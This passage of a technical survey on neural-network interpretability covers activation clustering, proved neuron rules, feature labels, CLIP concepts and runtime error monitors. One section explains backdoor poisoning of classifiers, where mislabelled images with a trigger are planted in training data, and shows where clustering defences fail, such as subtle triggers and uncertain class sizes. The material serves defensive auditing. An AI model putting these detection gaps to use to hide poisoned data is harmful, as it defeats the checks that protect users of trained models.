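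The result depends on how step 2 summarises the grids. In an early layer of Inception V3, another ImageNet network, summarising each grid by its highest value grouped images with artificial white backgrounds with images that merely had bright areas. Using the average instead divided the white-background images into three clusters, and using both the average and the standard deviation put most of them into one.

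Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine learning practitioners to write short titles for some of the clusters, and the titles mostly agreed. But the researchers had chosen which clusters to show, and they caution that people can agree on a concept the network does not use.

### How many inputs belong to a cluster

Even when example clusters look good, the method can leave most of a dataset unclustered. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, repeated the method on ResNet-50 with the recommended settings, and between 73 and 95 percent of the images remained outside any cluster. Changing how the method scales and compares activations did not solve this. Another way of selecting clusters in HDBSCAN left fewer images out, but it tends to produce broader groups, which Bäuerle and colleagues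 had avoided because they are harder to interpret.

Tuononen and colleagues were mainly interested in a network that decodes radio signals. When they tuned the clustering settings to leave out as few signals as possible, nearly all of them fell into one large cluster. A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a continuous path that followed the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of a signal relative to background noise. This makes physical sense because signals get worse gradually, and conventional receivers adjust to them in the same way. When activations vary continuously like this, any division into groups is somewhat arbitrary.

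Classifiers are more likely to form groups, because they are trained to separate classes. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) compressed the hidden activations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers into a map. Inputs of the same class lay close together, and most errors occurred at the edges of these groups.

### Clustering neurons first

Two inputs may be alike in one respect and different in another, which a single clustering of whole activation vectors can't express. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) therefore first groups neurons that behave similarly across the training data. Each group, called a factor, is intended to capture one aspect of the input. *TreeView* then clusters the inputs separately for each factor, so with five factors each input has five cluster labels.

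A decision tree then predicts the class from these labels. TreeView's trees test which cluster an input belongs to, while Prophecy's test individual neurons. For any prediction, the user can follow the path through the tree to see which factor ruled out which classes.

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested TreeView on 2,310 small image regions from seven outdoor categories, such as grass, sky and cement. They report accuracies of 96 and 94 percent, apparently for the network and the tree. The two can have similar accuracy and still disagree on some regions, and even when they agree, the tree could reach the answer for a different reason.

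### Finding poisoned training data

Poisoned data provides a clearer test of a clustering algorithm than most datasets, where nobody knows which groups it should find, because the researchers plant one of the groups themselves. In a backdoor attack, someone adds mislabelled training examples that contain a trigger, such as images of stop signs with a yellow sticky note that are labelled as speed limits. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with a note as a speed limit.

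In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the network assigns the poisoned and genuine examples to the same class for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect the difference. Their method trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each class, it then reduces the activation vectors to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

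On MNIST with 10 percent of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97 percent accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels reached only 58.61 percent, so the separation depended on the network's activations. Accuracy was 100 percent on traffic signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. The method also worked after the researchers merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class. The clusters still separated the poison from the rest and did not split the class by digit.

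But k-means produces two clusters whether or not a class contains poison. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split more evenly, whereas poison forms a smaller cluster.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well separated the clusters are, and should be higher for a poisoned class.
- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. Divide the number of examples that get their given label by the number that get the most common other class. A result below 1 suggests poison.

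The table shows the results for four classes, each with and without poison.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Reclassification, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

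The class of warning signs shows the limits of the two tests that need less computation. Its silhouette score was the same with and without poison, and when poisoned it split almost exactly like the clean class for the digit 4. Reclassification gave the right answer for every class in the study, but it requires training another network.

Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering cannot separate the data well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores could not distinguish clean image sets from those that included backdoor images, and some clean sets scored higher. This test was harder than the one Chen and colleagues had designed the method for, because the triggers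 exploited weaknesses of normally trained networks, which had never learned from poisoned examples.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) examined false alarms on clean images. The method flagged none of 4,708 chest X-rays in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, it raised false alarms with some random seeds but not others, and the paper does not explain why.

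The same paper points out that the share of poison within the target class matters more than its share of the whole dataset. If the class originally makes up a share q of the data and the poison a share p, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). When p is 5 percent, this is one third for a class that makes up 10 percent of the data, but only 9 percent for a class that makes up half. A defender who looks for a small cluster therefore needs to know how large the class was before the attack, and an attacker may have made that hard to find out.

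Attackers can also adapt. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, describes the field as an arms race. A cluster can still give an auditor a short list of suspicious examples to inspect, but finding no suspicious cluster does not show that the data is clean.

### The three groupings compared

| | Layer property | NAP (Geng and colleagues) | Cluster of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
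| What defines the group | A condition on some neurons of one layer | The on/off states that most inputs of a class share, usually across several layers | Closeness of activation vectors in a particular dataset |
| Is an output guaranteed? | Yes, by definition, but a candidate rule needs a proof first | Only after a proof, which may cover only a box around one input | No |
| What the user must choose | Postcondition, layer, dataset, and on/off states or thresholds | Class, training inputs and δ | Dataset, layer, scaling, measure of distance, and clustering algorithm with its settings |

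## Explaining predictions with groups of inputs

The MNIST rule for digit 2 in the *Prophecy* paper requires seven neurons of a 32-neuron layer to be on and eight to be off. This defines a group of images, but a reader cannot tell from the list of neurons what the images have in common. Researchers have tried to make such groups understandable by translating the conditions into ranges of input values, identifying which values within a particular input matter, and attaching names such as "shadow present".

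### Fitting a box inside a region

An input property describes its region with linear inequalities, each of which can involve every input. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues simplified this description by fitting a box inside the region. A box gives each input its own range, from a lowest value lo to a highest value hi, regardless of the other inputs' values.

The box lies inside the region if each inequality holds at the corner of the box where it is hardest to satisfy. For a neuron that must be off, the inequality is w · X + v ≤ 0. The left side is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its hi and every input with a negative weight is at its lo, so the method substitutes those values. For a neuron that must be on, it substitutes the opposite ones. This gives linear inequalities in the lo and hi values, and a linear programming solver finds the box that satisfies them with the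 largest sum of hi − lo over all inputs.

In the toy network, the pattern "a on, b off" requires x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Every point in a box meets these conditions if lo1 − hi2 > 0 and hi1 + hi2 ≤ 0. If x1 may range from −1 to 3 and x2 from −4 to 0, one such box has x1 from −1 to 2 and x2 from −4 to −2, and another has x1 from −1 to 3 and x2 from −4 to −3. Both have a total width of 5, the maximum. Since many boxes can fit, Gopinath and colleagues asked for ones that contain as many of the supporting inputs as possible.

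A proof for the region also covers the box, because the box lies inside the region. But each box describes only part of one convex piece, so a layer property made of thousands of pieces needs thousands of boxes to describe it.

### A box that experts could check

Boxes work best when each input has its own meaning, as in ACAS Xu. The next table shows one of the boxes for "clear of conflict" that domain experts validated.

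| Input | Range in the box | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 31,900 to 37,976 feet | 6 to 7 miles |
| Angle to the intruder | 1.684 to 2.5133 radians | To the left, from just behind the wing to well behind it |
| Intruder's relative heading | −2.83 radians | Almost the opposite direction |
| Own speed | 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second | |
| Intruder's speed | 300 feet per second | |

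The two aircraft have passed each other several miles apart, so "clear of conflict" makes sense. An engineer can judge this at a glance, which is impossible with a list of on and off neurons.

However, the box allows only one heading and one speed for the intruder, so it has no volume in the five-dimensional input space. Of the 20 further boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 also fix at least one input to a single value. The method contributes to this because it never extends a range beyond the values found among the supporting inputs. If those inputs all have the same heading, the box allows only that heading, even if the region around them is wider.

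Gopinath and colleagues computed boxes for proved properties, but also for patterns with high support that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours. In their second example, they report that the network advises a strong left turn when a slow intruder is 499 feet away on the right. All 3,600 input properties that they report proving for this network concern "clear of conflict", so this box presumably came from an unproved pattern. The experts could confirm that turning left is sensible in this situation, but not that the network gives this advice everywhere in the box.

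### Pictures of handwritten digits

For MNIST, a box is a list of 784 pixel ranges, which is no easier to read than the original inequalities. Gopinath and colleagues therefore made images from the boxes by setting every pixel to the lowest value, the highest value or the middle of its range, and by drawing random values from the lower and upper halves. These images were not in the training set, but they meet the same pattern as the original.

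The pictures from a single input property all resembled one original image. For a layer property, Gopinath and colleagues picked five supporting images at random, computed a box for the convex piece around each, and drew the darkest and lightest pictures from each box. These pictures showed the same digit written in different ways, which the researchers took as a sign that layer properties can capture features that different images share.

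The pictures are weak evidence for that. The rule was selected because the network gives all its supporting images the same class. Since the network is usually right, five random members would probably show the same digit whatever the neurons respond to. A better test would check whether people can tell the supporting images from images of the same digit that do not meet the rule. The paper does not report such a test.

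Boxes can also help developers understand and correct a network's errors. In one example from the paper, the network classified a handwritten 1 as a 2. The researchers extracted a pattern and a box from this image and used them to get many more images with the same error. A developer can study these images or use them to retrain the network.

### Which input values matter

Another method finds which of a single input's values are needed to keep it in the group. It first fixes all of them, for example x1 = 5 and x2 = −1. Then, much as Coarsen does with neurons, it frees one value at a time and keeps it free only if a verifier proves that the values still fixed guarantee the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues call the result a minimal assignment, and in 2025 they described it as a "formal explanation".

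On network 1_1 of ACAS Xu, they applied this to a layer 2 pattern for "clear of conflict" that about 51,700 inputs satisfied. For one of these inputs, the method kept three values: a distance of 48,608 feet, an angle of −3.14 radians to the intruder and a relative heading of −2.83 radians. The speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant. The intruder is directly behind, about nine miles away, and flying in almost the opposite direction, so the aircraft are moving apart however fast they fly. Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid property of the network that they had not known about.

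The finding is easy to understand but narrow. It applies only to an altitude of exactly 48,608 feet and to those exact angles, so it doesn't cover 48,000 feet. It also shows only that changing the speeds cannot take the input out of the pattern. Showing that the speeds can't change the advice would also require a proof that the pattern guarantees "clear of conflict", which the paper does not report for this layer 2 pattern.

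The answer can also depend on the order in which the method frees the values. Take the toy rule "c on" and the input (5, −1), and suppose x1 must be between 0 and 5 and x2 between −1 and 2. If the method frees x1 first, it ends with "x2 = −1", which is enough to keep c on for every allowed x1. If it frees x2 first, it ends with "x1 = 5", which is also enough. Both explanations are correct, even though x1 is irrelevant in one and x2 in the other. The allowed ranges matter too. If x1 and x2 could be any numbers, the method could not free either.

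For an image, the result would be a set of pixels whose values keep the image in the group whatever the other pixels are. Finding this set could take up to 784 verifier calls. Finding the smallest such set is harder, so Gopinath and colleagues settled for a set from which no single value can be removed.

### Naming a feature instead of a class

Both methods describe a group by its input values, which does not help much if the inputs are pixels. In feature-guided analysis, which Gopinath and colleagues first published in 2023, people first label images by whether a feature such as a shadow is present. They then train a decision tree to predict the label from thresholds on the neurons' values. The procedure is otherwise the same as for layer properties.

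The researchers first tried this on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses a runway image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. They labelled 450 images by hand, using half to find rules and half to test them. The second network, YOLOv4-Tiny, detects objects in street scenes for autonomous driving. Its images already had labels for features such as parked vehicles, so the researchers could use 2,000 to find rules and another 2,000 to test them. The table shows results for some features, as Formica and colleagues reprinted them in 2025.

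| Network | Feature | Conditions | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |
| TaxiNet | Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| TaxiNet | No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
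| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Parked vehicle present | 10 | 71% | 20% |

Some of the TaxiNet rules are short and accurate, but others failed. Only five training images satisfied the rule for "no skid marks", and it was never right on the held-out images. Even the good results are based on few images. For instance, the recall for shadows is consistent with 9 out of 13 images.

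The rules did worse on the street scenes, with 100 percent precision on the training images but an average of only 74.25 percent on the held-out ones. The layer has 798,720 neurons, about 400 for every training image, so a tree can easily find some that separate the training images by chance. The precision figures are also hard to judge because the reprinted results do not include the share of images that have each attribute. If 90 percent of street images contained a vehicle, a precision of 91 percent for "vehicle present" would be barely better than always predicting a vehicle.

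The shadow rule led to the most useful finding, which was that TaxiNet's estimates were poor on images with a shadow. Many of them broke the experts' limits of one metre and five degrees. Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion without looking at neurons, by varying conditions such as the time of day and the weather in a simulator. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of an Aircraft Taxiing System with VERIFAI* (2020) reports that TaxiNet could make errors when the aircraft's shadow was visible. The hand-made labels might have been enough to discover this, but the rules can label new images automatically. Rules derived from 450 labelled images provided centre-line labels for 1,901 of 2,000 test images.

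### The replication

In 2025 Formica and colleagues tried to repeat the study, but the code was not public and the TaxiNet data belonged to Boeing. For the street scenes, the original team had not shared its retrained network, its training settings or its selection of 4,000 images from a collection of 93,000. Formica and colleagues therefore wrote their own version of the method, adapting code from Prophecy, and tested it on MNIST and on microscope images of lymphoma. The table compares the averages for the best rule per label.

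| Dataset | Labels | Conditions | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (original study) | 12 | 3.5 | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (original study) | 8 | 18.1 | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| MNIST (replication) | 14 | 23.4 | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 6 | 14.0 | 99.37% | 46.08% |

Formica and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the method's maturity and support wider use. Precision was much higher than in the original study, but the test was easier. The features were the classes themselves, such as "digit 7" or one type of lymphoma, or unions of classes, such as "1, 4 or 7" for digits with a straight line. The networks had learned to separate these classes, so the layers near the output had to contain the information, whereas TaxiNet had not been trained to report shadows. The replication also had far more data, with about 6,000 training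 images per digit, compared with about 225 runway images for all features together.

The lymphoma labels may also have come from a neural network instead of the original diagnoses. The researchers cut 374 large images, each with one diagnosis, into 514,624 small patches. Some patches may show no sign of disease, so the researchers kept only the 442,398 that an existing network classified with a score above 95 percent. They count these patches by the type each was "classified as", which suggests that they used the network's classifications as labels. If so, the rules predicted the confident answers of a network with the same design as the one under study. That is much easier than recognising the disease, and errors the two networks share would count as correct.

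The replication is more informative about recall, which varied widely between networks on held-out images, as it had on training images in the earlier comparison of architectures and retrained networks. On lymphoma, for example, average recall ranged from 46.08 to 90.06 percent. Networks that perform the same task can therefore differ in whether a single rule covers most of a feature or many rules are needed.

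Recall also depended on the choice of feature. Formica and colleagues tried all 375 sets of two, three or four digits on one MNIST network and ranked them by training recall. "0 or 6" ranked first and had a held-out recall of 97.91 percent. Their feature for round shapes, "0, 6, 8 or 9", had a held-out recall of 70.73 percent. None of the four sets they had chosen for visual similarity made the top ten, but "1 or 6" did. They take this to suggest that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning.

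But the ranking does not support this very well. The top four also include "4 or 9" and "1 or 7", pairs that people often confuse in handwriting. One of the researchers' own pairs, "6 or 9", looks similar mainly when one digit is upside down, and MNIST digits are upright. Recall also measures how much of a set one path through a tree can cover, not how similar the set's members look to the network.

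Formica and colleagues consider rules with about 20 conditions compact enough for engineers to interpret, but they did not test this with engineers. Some networks allow shorter rules. On the second lymphoma network, Formica and colleagues found in 2026 that the best rules had 4.5 conditions on average and a held-out recall of 88.84 percent. Even when a rule is short, a reader understands the label "shadow present" because a person wrote it, and the thresholds in the rule add nothing to its meaning.

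### Names from vision-language models

Labelling images by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to take names from vision-language models, which are trained on images and captions. One of these, OpenAI's CLIP, turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Images and captions that fit together point in similar directions, so comparing an image's direction with that of the caption "a photo of a metallic object" can give CLIP's measure of how metallic the image looks.

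Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, applied this to a different network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes such as truck, car and cat. The group again included Gopinath and Păsăreanu. Their method has three steps:

1. Average CLIP's directions for several captions about a concept, such as "wheels".
2. Learn a linear formula that translates the ResNet's last internal representation of an image into CLIP's representation of the same image.
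3. Translate the ResNet's representation of a new image and compare it with two concepts. If it is closer to "wheels" than to "ears", then "wheels > ears" holds.

People decide which concepts are relevant to each class, but they don't have to label individual images with concepts. For trucks, the expected comparisons held for most test images, except the comparisons involving the concept "text".

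Mangal and colleagues also used groups from the 2019 method, reasoning that a network might use different concepts for different images of one class. They extracted neuron patterns for each class, which gave 11 groups for trucks and 10 for cars, and drew a box around the internal representations of each group's members. A solver then searched each box for violations, such as a point that the network would classify as a truck but that was closer to "ears" than to "wheels". Each search took only seconds because the network's final step is linear. When the solver found a violation, it also measured how large the violation could get, so the researchers could compare groups. As with other boxes around data, some points inside may not correspond to any image.

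The results depend on the translation into CLIP's terms, which is imperfect. The formula accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's representations of the test images. Mangal and colleagues show an image of a ship that CLIP classified correctly but the ResNet classified as a frog. When the ResNet's representation of the image was translated, CLIP also classified it as a frog. They cite this as evidence that the two models' representations do not match perfectly.

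A year later, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, interpreted the same kind of disagreement as a fault in the ResNet. If CLIP gets an image right but the translated representation leads to a different answer, they blame the encoder, the part of the ResNet that builds the representation. If the translated representation also leads to the right answer, they blame the head, the final step. Of 145 ResNet errors that CLIP did not share, they assigned 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head. But a poor translation could look the same as a faulty encoder, so some of the 61 may be due to errors in the translation formula.

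Hu and colleagues checked the method by damaging the network. After they changed weights in the encoder, the method assigned 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. After they changed weights in the head, it assigned 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method therefore usually works for large faults. It did worse when they damaged only one block late in the encoder, assigning 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head.

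The concepts also gave some idea of what went wrong. For trucks with encoder errors, comparisons involving "wheels" or "text" were among those that changed most often, but so were comparisons such as "mane" against "beak", which have nothing to do with trucks. One of the two concepts is always closer to the picture, even if neither is in it, so an analyst can easily read meaning into an arbitrary result.

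Other methods name individual neurons. They typically collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and use a model to describe what the images have in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out that this produces vague names because such images share many things. It therefore adds similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. *LINE* (2026) labels neurons without training a new model. *CFM* (2026) found that its automatic names were significantly closer to human annotators' short labels than a random baseline was, though such a baseline is easy to beat.

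Such names could in principle turn a rule into a sentence, but they do not fit its conditions well. An on/off rule depends only on whether each neuron is on or off, while the names often describe only a neuron's strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions a method that divides a neuron's range into five parts and explains each separately, which suggests that one name may not cover the whole range. The rule for digit 2 also requires eight neurons to be off, and it is hard to picture an input by eight named things it lacks.

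### Is a rule an explanation?

A proved rule gives a sufficient condition for an output. Someone who asks why a network made a prediction usually also wants to know what caused it, and the condition in the rule may not be the cause.

Suppose the toy network had a third neuron in its second layer, e, which computes the same value as c but has outgoing weights of zero. Then e is on exactly when c is on, so "e on" is a true and minimal layer property for class 1, with the same support as "c on". A decision tree could use either property equally well, even though e has no effect on any prediction.

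Proving a rule without using the earlier layers is a stricter check that can exclude such cases, because the proof must also cover activations that no input produces. A rule that passes holds even if someone sets the layer's other neurons by hand. The rule "c on, d off" passes. The rule "e on" fails, because with c = 0 and d = 2 the network would predict class 2. The rule "c on" fails for the same reason even though c influences the output, so failing the check does not show that a neuron is irrelevant.

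More than one rule can explain the same output. The input (1, −1) meets both "c on" and "a on, b off", and each guarantees class 1. A tree for another layer or from another dataset can also give a different true rule for the same input. Because a layer property is one-way, it does not show what would have to change for the network to decide differently, which is often what someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know.

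Finally, the neurons in a rule may not stand for anything a person would recognise, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Beyond Top Activations* cites a method that describes such a neuron as a mixture, for example "3 × dog + 2 × cat". If a rule requires this neuron to be on, the group of inputs that satisfy it may contain dogs and cats only because both activate the neuron. The rule would still be true, and a verifier could still prove it.

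### Heat maps, Anchors and probes

Gopinath and colleagues defend their rules by comparing them with other kinds of explanation. A heat map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, searches for features of an input that are almost always enough to produce the same prediction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations.

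| Method | What it covers | What it states | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | One input | How much each pixel contributed | A formula for dividing up the credit |
| Anchors | Inputs that share certain features | These features nearly always give this output | Tests on sampled inputs |
| Proved layer property | Every input that meets a condition | The condition guarantees this output | A proof |
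| Probe | Inputs with a labelled concept | The activations reveal the concept | Tests on held-out data |

Their main argument against heat maps is that they explain only a single prediction, without any guarantee, while an input property covers a whole region of inputs and comes with a proof. If a heat map highlights the loop of a 6, the network might still change its answer when a pixel outside the loop changes. With a minimal assignment, a verifier has proved that changing the pixels outside the assignment won't change the answer.

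This is an advantage, but the region can be very small. Of the 22 input properties that the 2019 paper lists for MNIST, seven cover no more than four images each, and two of those cover just one. A rule like that is close to an explanation of a single image, although it also holds for unseen images nearby. Layer properties cover far more images, but they are harder to prove and to picture. Heat maps also have a different use, which is to show where in the image the evidence lies. In the runway study, the researchers used heat maps to check that the neurons in the rule for "centre line present" were responding to the centre line.

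Anchors are a closer match. Gopinath and colleagues note that their input properties can be regarded as anchors, since both are sufficient conditions for a prediction. Anchors treats the network as a black box, changes the input many times and observes the output, so its rules hold with high probability for the kinds of change it tried. Input properties come from the network's own neurons and, once proved, hold without exception. Anchors needs no access to the weights and no verifier, and its conditions refer directly to the input. An unproved layer property, such as a candidate rule with 98 percent precision on held-out data, offers the same kind of assurance as an anchor but is harder to read.

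The *Prophecy* paper notes that a probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the output does not depend on that concept, so researchers need a separate step, such as changing the activations, to establish a causal link. Prophecy's rules for a predicted class refer to the output directly, but feature-guided analysis replaces the class with a label such as "shadow present", which turns the rule into a decision-tree probe. The three conditions of the shadow rule show that TaxiNet's neurons carry information about shadows, but not that the network uses this information to estimate the aircraft's position.

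TaxiNet's larger errors on images with shadows make this plausible. But shadows appear only at certain times of day and in certain weather, so the errors could come from something else about those images, such as the glare of a low sun. To test this, researchers could render a runway scene with and without the shadow, changing nothing else, and compare the network's estimates. They could also set the neurons in the rule to the values they have without a shadow and see whether the error disappears.

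## Auditing a model: runtime checks, testing, backdoors and repair

A rule that picks out a network's errors can be useful before anyone knows what causes those errors. If the network gives wrong answers for most inputs that meet the rule, a system can refer new inputs that meet it to a person. Engineers can also use such rules to test a network, look for a planted backdoor or correct the weights.

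### Voting on whether a prediction is right

Once a network is in use, there are no labels to check its predictions against. Prophecy's monitor uses neuron activations to try to detect which predictions are wrong. An engineer first runs the network on labelled data and marks each prediction as correct or incorrect. Prophecy then trains a decision tree at each of several layers to predict these marks from that layer's activations. For a new input, each tree casts one vote, and the monitor tags the prediction "correct" or "incorrect" by majority, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. All votes count equally, so a rule satisfied by three training inputs can cancel out one satisfied by three thousand.

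Prophecy originally checked an input against its list of pure rules one by one. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues added the option of sending the input down each stored tree, which requires only the tests along one path per tree. This cut the running time for image networks by 69.59 percent on average. The two options can give different answers because an input may meet none of the pure rules in the list, whereas a tree always returns a vote, even from a mixed leaf.

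### A comparison with two rivals

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared this monitor with two others. The researchers included Gopinath and Păsăreanu, who helped develop Prophecy and so were evaluating their own tool.

The first competing method, SelfChecker, learns which activations are typical of each class at each layer. For a new input, it finds the class that best fits the activations at each selected layer, and raises an alarm if the classes for most of these layers differ from the network's prediction. The second, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the network's output and works backwards through the weights to derive conditions on the inputs. It predicts an error when a new input violates these conditions more than validation data typically do.

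The tests used 29 small networks for tabular data on bank customers, credit risk, house prices and diabetes, and one network for CIFAR-10 photographs. SelfChecker crashed on the tabular data and DeepInfer crashed on the photographs, so the researchers had to modify both tools. Prophecy ran on all the networks without modification.

The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the tabular data, the published averages are 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On the photographs, Prophecy scored 0.06. The network classified nearly all its training images correctly, which left Prophecy few errors to learn from. When Prophecy balanced the correctly and incorrectly classified examples before building its decision trees, its score rose to 0.50.

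However, the published counts contain a mistake. A true positive should be an error that the monitor caught, but the results list 3,938 true positives for DeepInfer on the photographs, where the network made only 1,955 errors. The true and false positives appear to be swapped for both DeepInfer and Prophecy. On all 30 networks, the "false positives" plus the missed errors equal the network's total errors, as the true positives plus the missed errors should. The next table shows the rates for the photographs before and after swapping the two columns back.

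| Monitor | Errors caught, published | False alarms, published | Errors caught, corrected | False alarms, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.89% | 2.29% | 9.51% | 1.13% |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 73.96% | 17.88% | 72.79% | 18.78% |
| SelfChecker | 63.63% | 2.57% | 63.63% | 2.57% |
| DeepInfer | 89.48% | 26.65% | 76.32% | 48.95% |

"False alarms" here means the share of correct predictions that the monitor flagged. SelfChecker's counts for this network add up and need no correction.

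The correction matters most for DeepInfer, which the paper ranks best on average. Its score on the photographs falls from 0.63 to 0.22, and its average on the tables falls from 0.41 to −0.05, no better than guessing. Prophecy's average on the tables falls from 0.31 to 0.21. For 16 of the 29 table networks, SelfChecker's counts do not match the number of errors the network made. On the other 13, SelfChecker averages 0.24 and Prophecy 0.25.

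SelfChecker was therefore clearly the best monitor for the photographs, while SelfChecker and Prophecy performed about equally on the tabular data. SelfChecker was much slower, taking 23 minutes to check the 10,000 test photographs, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy.

All nine credit networks classified exactly 67 of 100 test cases correctly, so they may have predicted the more common outcome every time. If so, a monitor that finds their errors is a second, better classifier.

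Whether a false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often the network is wrong. With balanced data, about half of Prophecy's alarms on the photographs were justified, but this network misclassified a fifth of its inputs. With the same detection and false alarm rates, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be justified for a network that was wrong only 1 percent of the time. People responding to the alarms would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

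### Warning about unfamiliar patterns

Other monitors need no examples of errors. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records the complete on/off pattern of one late layer for every training image the network classified correctly, with a separate list for each class. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor checks that class's list for the image's pattern and warns if it isn't there.

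In the toy network, the three example inputs with class 1 produce two patterns in the first layer, "a on, b off" and "a on, b on". The two with class 2 produce "a off, b on" and "a on, b on". The input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, which none of the five examples does, so the monitor would warn. The warning would be reasonable, since the network's two scores are tied for this input.

Requiring an exact match is strict when a layer has dozens of neurons, so Cheng and colleagues also accepted patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ neurons. For the toy network, even γ = 1 would be too loose, because the monitor would accept every possible two-neuron pattern for both classes and never warn.

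An MNIST network with 40 neurons in the monitored layer misclassified 119 of 10,000 images. The published percentages correspond to the following counts for those 10,000 images.

| Neurons that may differ (γ) | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize the last setting, at which the monitor gives no warning 99.4 percent of the time and almost a third of its warnings concern real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors. The strictest setting catches more than two thirds of them, with eight false alarms for every error caught. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary interruption.

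Loosening the match can also remove most false alarms while missing few additional errors. In a second test, the researchers monitored only stop signs, using the quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer that most influenced the stop-sign score. The percentages fit a set of 240 images, which would mean that the monitor flagged 79 images with γ = 0, including 8 errors, and 11 with γ = 3, including 6 errors. False alarms fell from 71 to 5 and the monitor flagged only two fewer errors, although with so few errors the result could easily have been different.

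On/off patterns ignore how strongly each neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training images of a class. These ranges form a box, like the one Prophecy draws around a rule's supporting inputs before a proof. If the activations of a class form several clusters, each cluster gets its own box. The monitor accepts a prediction only if the input's activations fall inside a box for the predicted class at every monitored layer. It never warns about an input used to build it, because the boxes already contain that input's activations.

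For class 1 in the toy network, the three example inputs give a box in which a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. The input (100, −100) has a = 200, so this monitor would warn, while the on/off monitor would accept it. Yet "a on, b off" is a proved layer property, so the network assigns the input to class 1. The warning means only that the input is unlike the training data, and the network may still be right.

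Henzinger and colleagues tried to detect inputs from classes the network had never learned, which it is bound to misclassify. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on every class. The networks' confidence did not reliably identify the unfamiliar inputs. One network trained on three kinds of clothing was often just as confident about images of a fourth.

Widening the boxes reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. With five known and five unknown digits, widening them by 9 percent was enough to remove every false alarm on the test images. Boxes were also faster, taking 2 seconds to check 10,000 MNIST images at four layers, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns at one layer. On a layer of 84 neurons, the program that stored all the on/off patterns ran out of memory. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*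 (2020) describes both monitors as versions of one algorithm and mentions a compromise, in which a neuron counts as on if its value exceeds its average rather than zero.

### Catching a backdoor trigger

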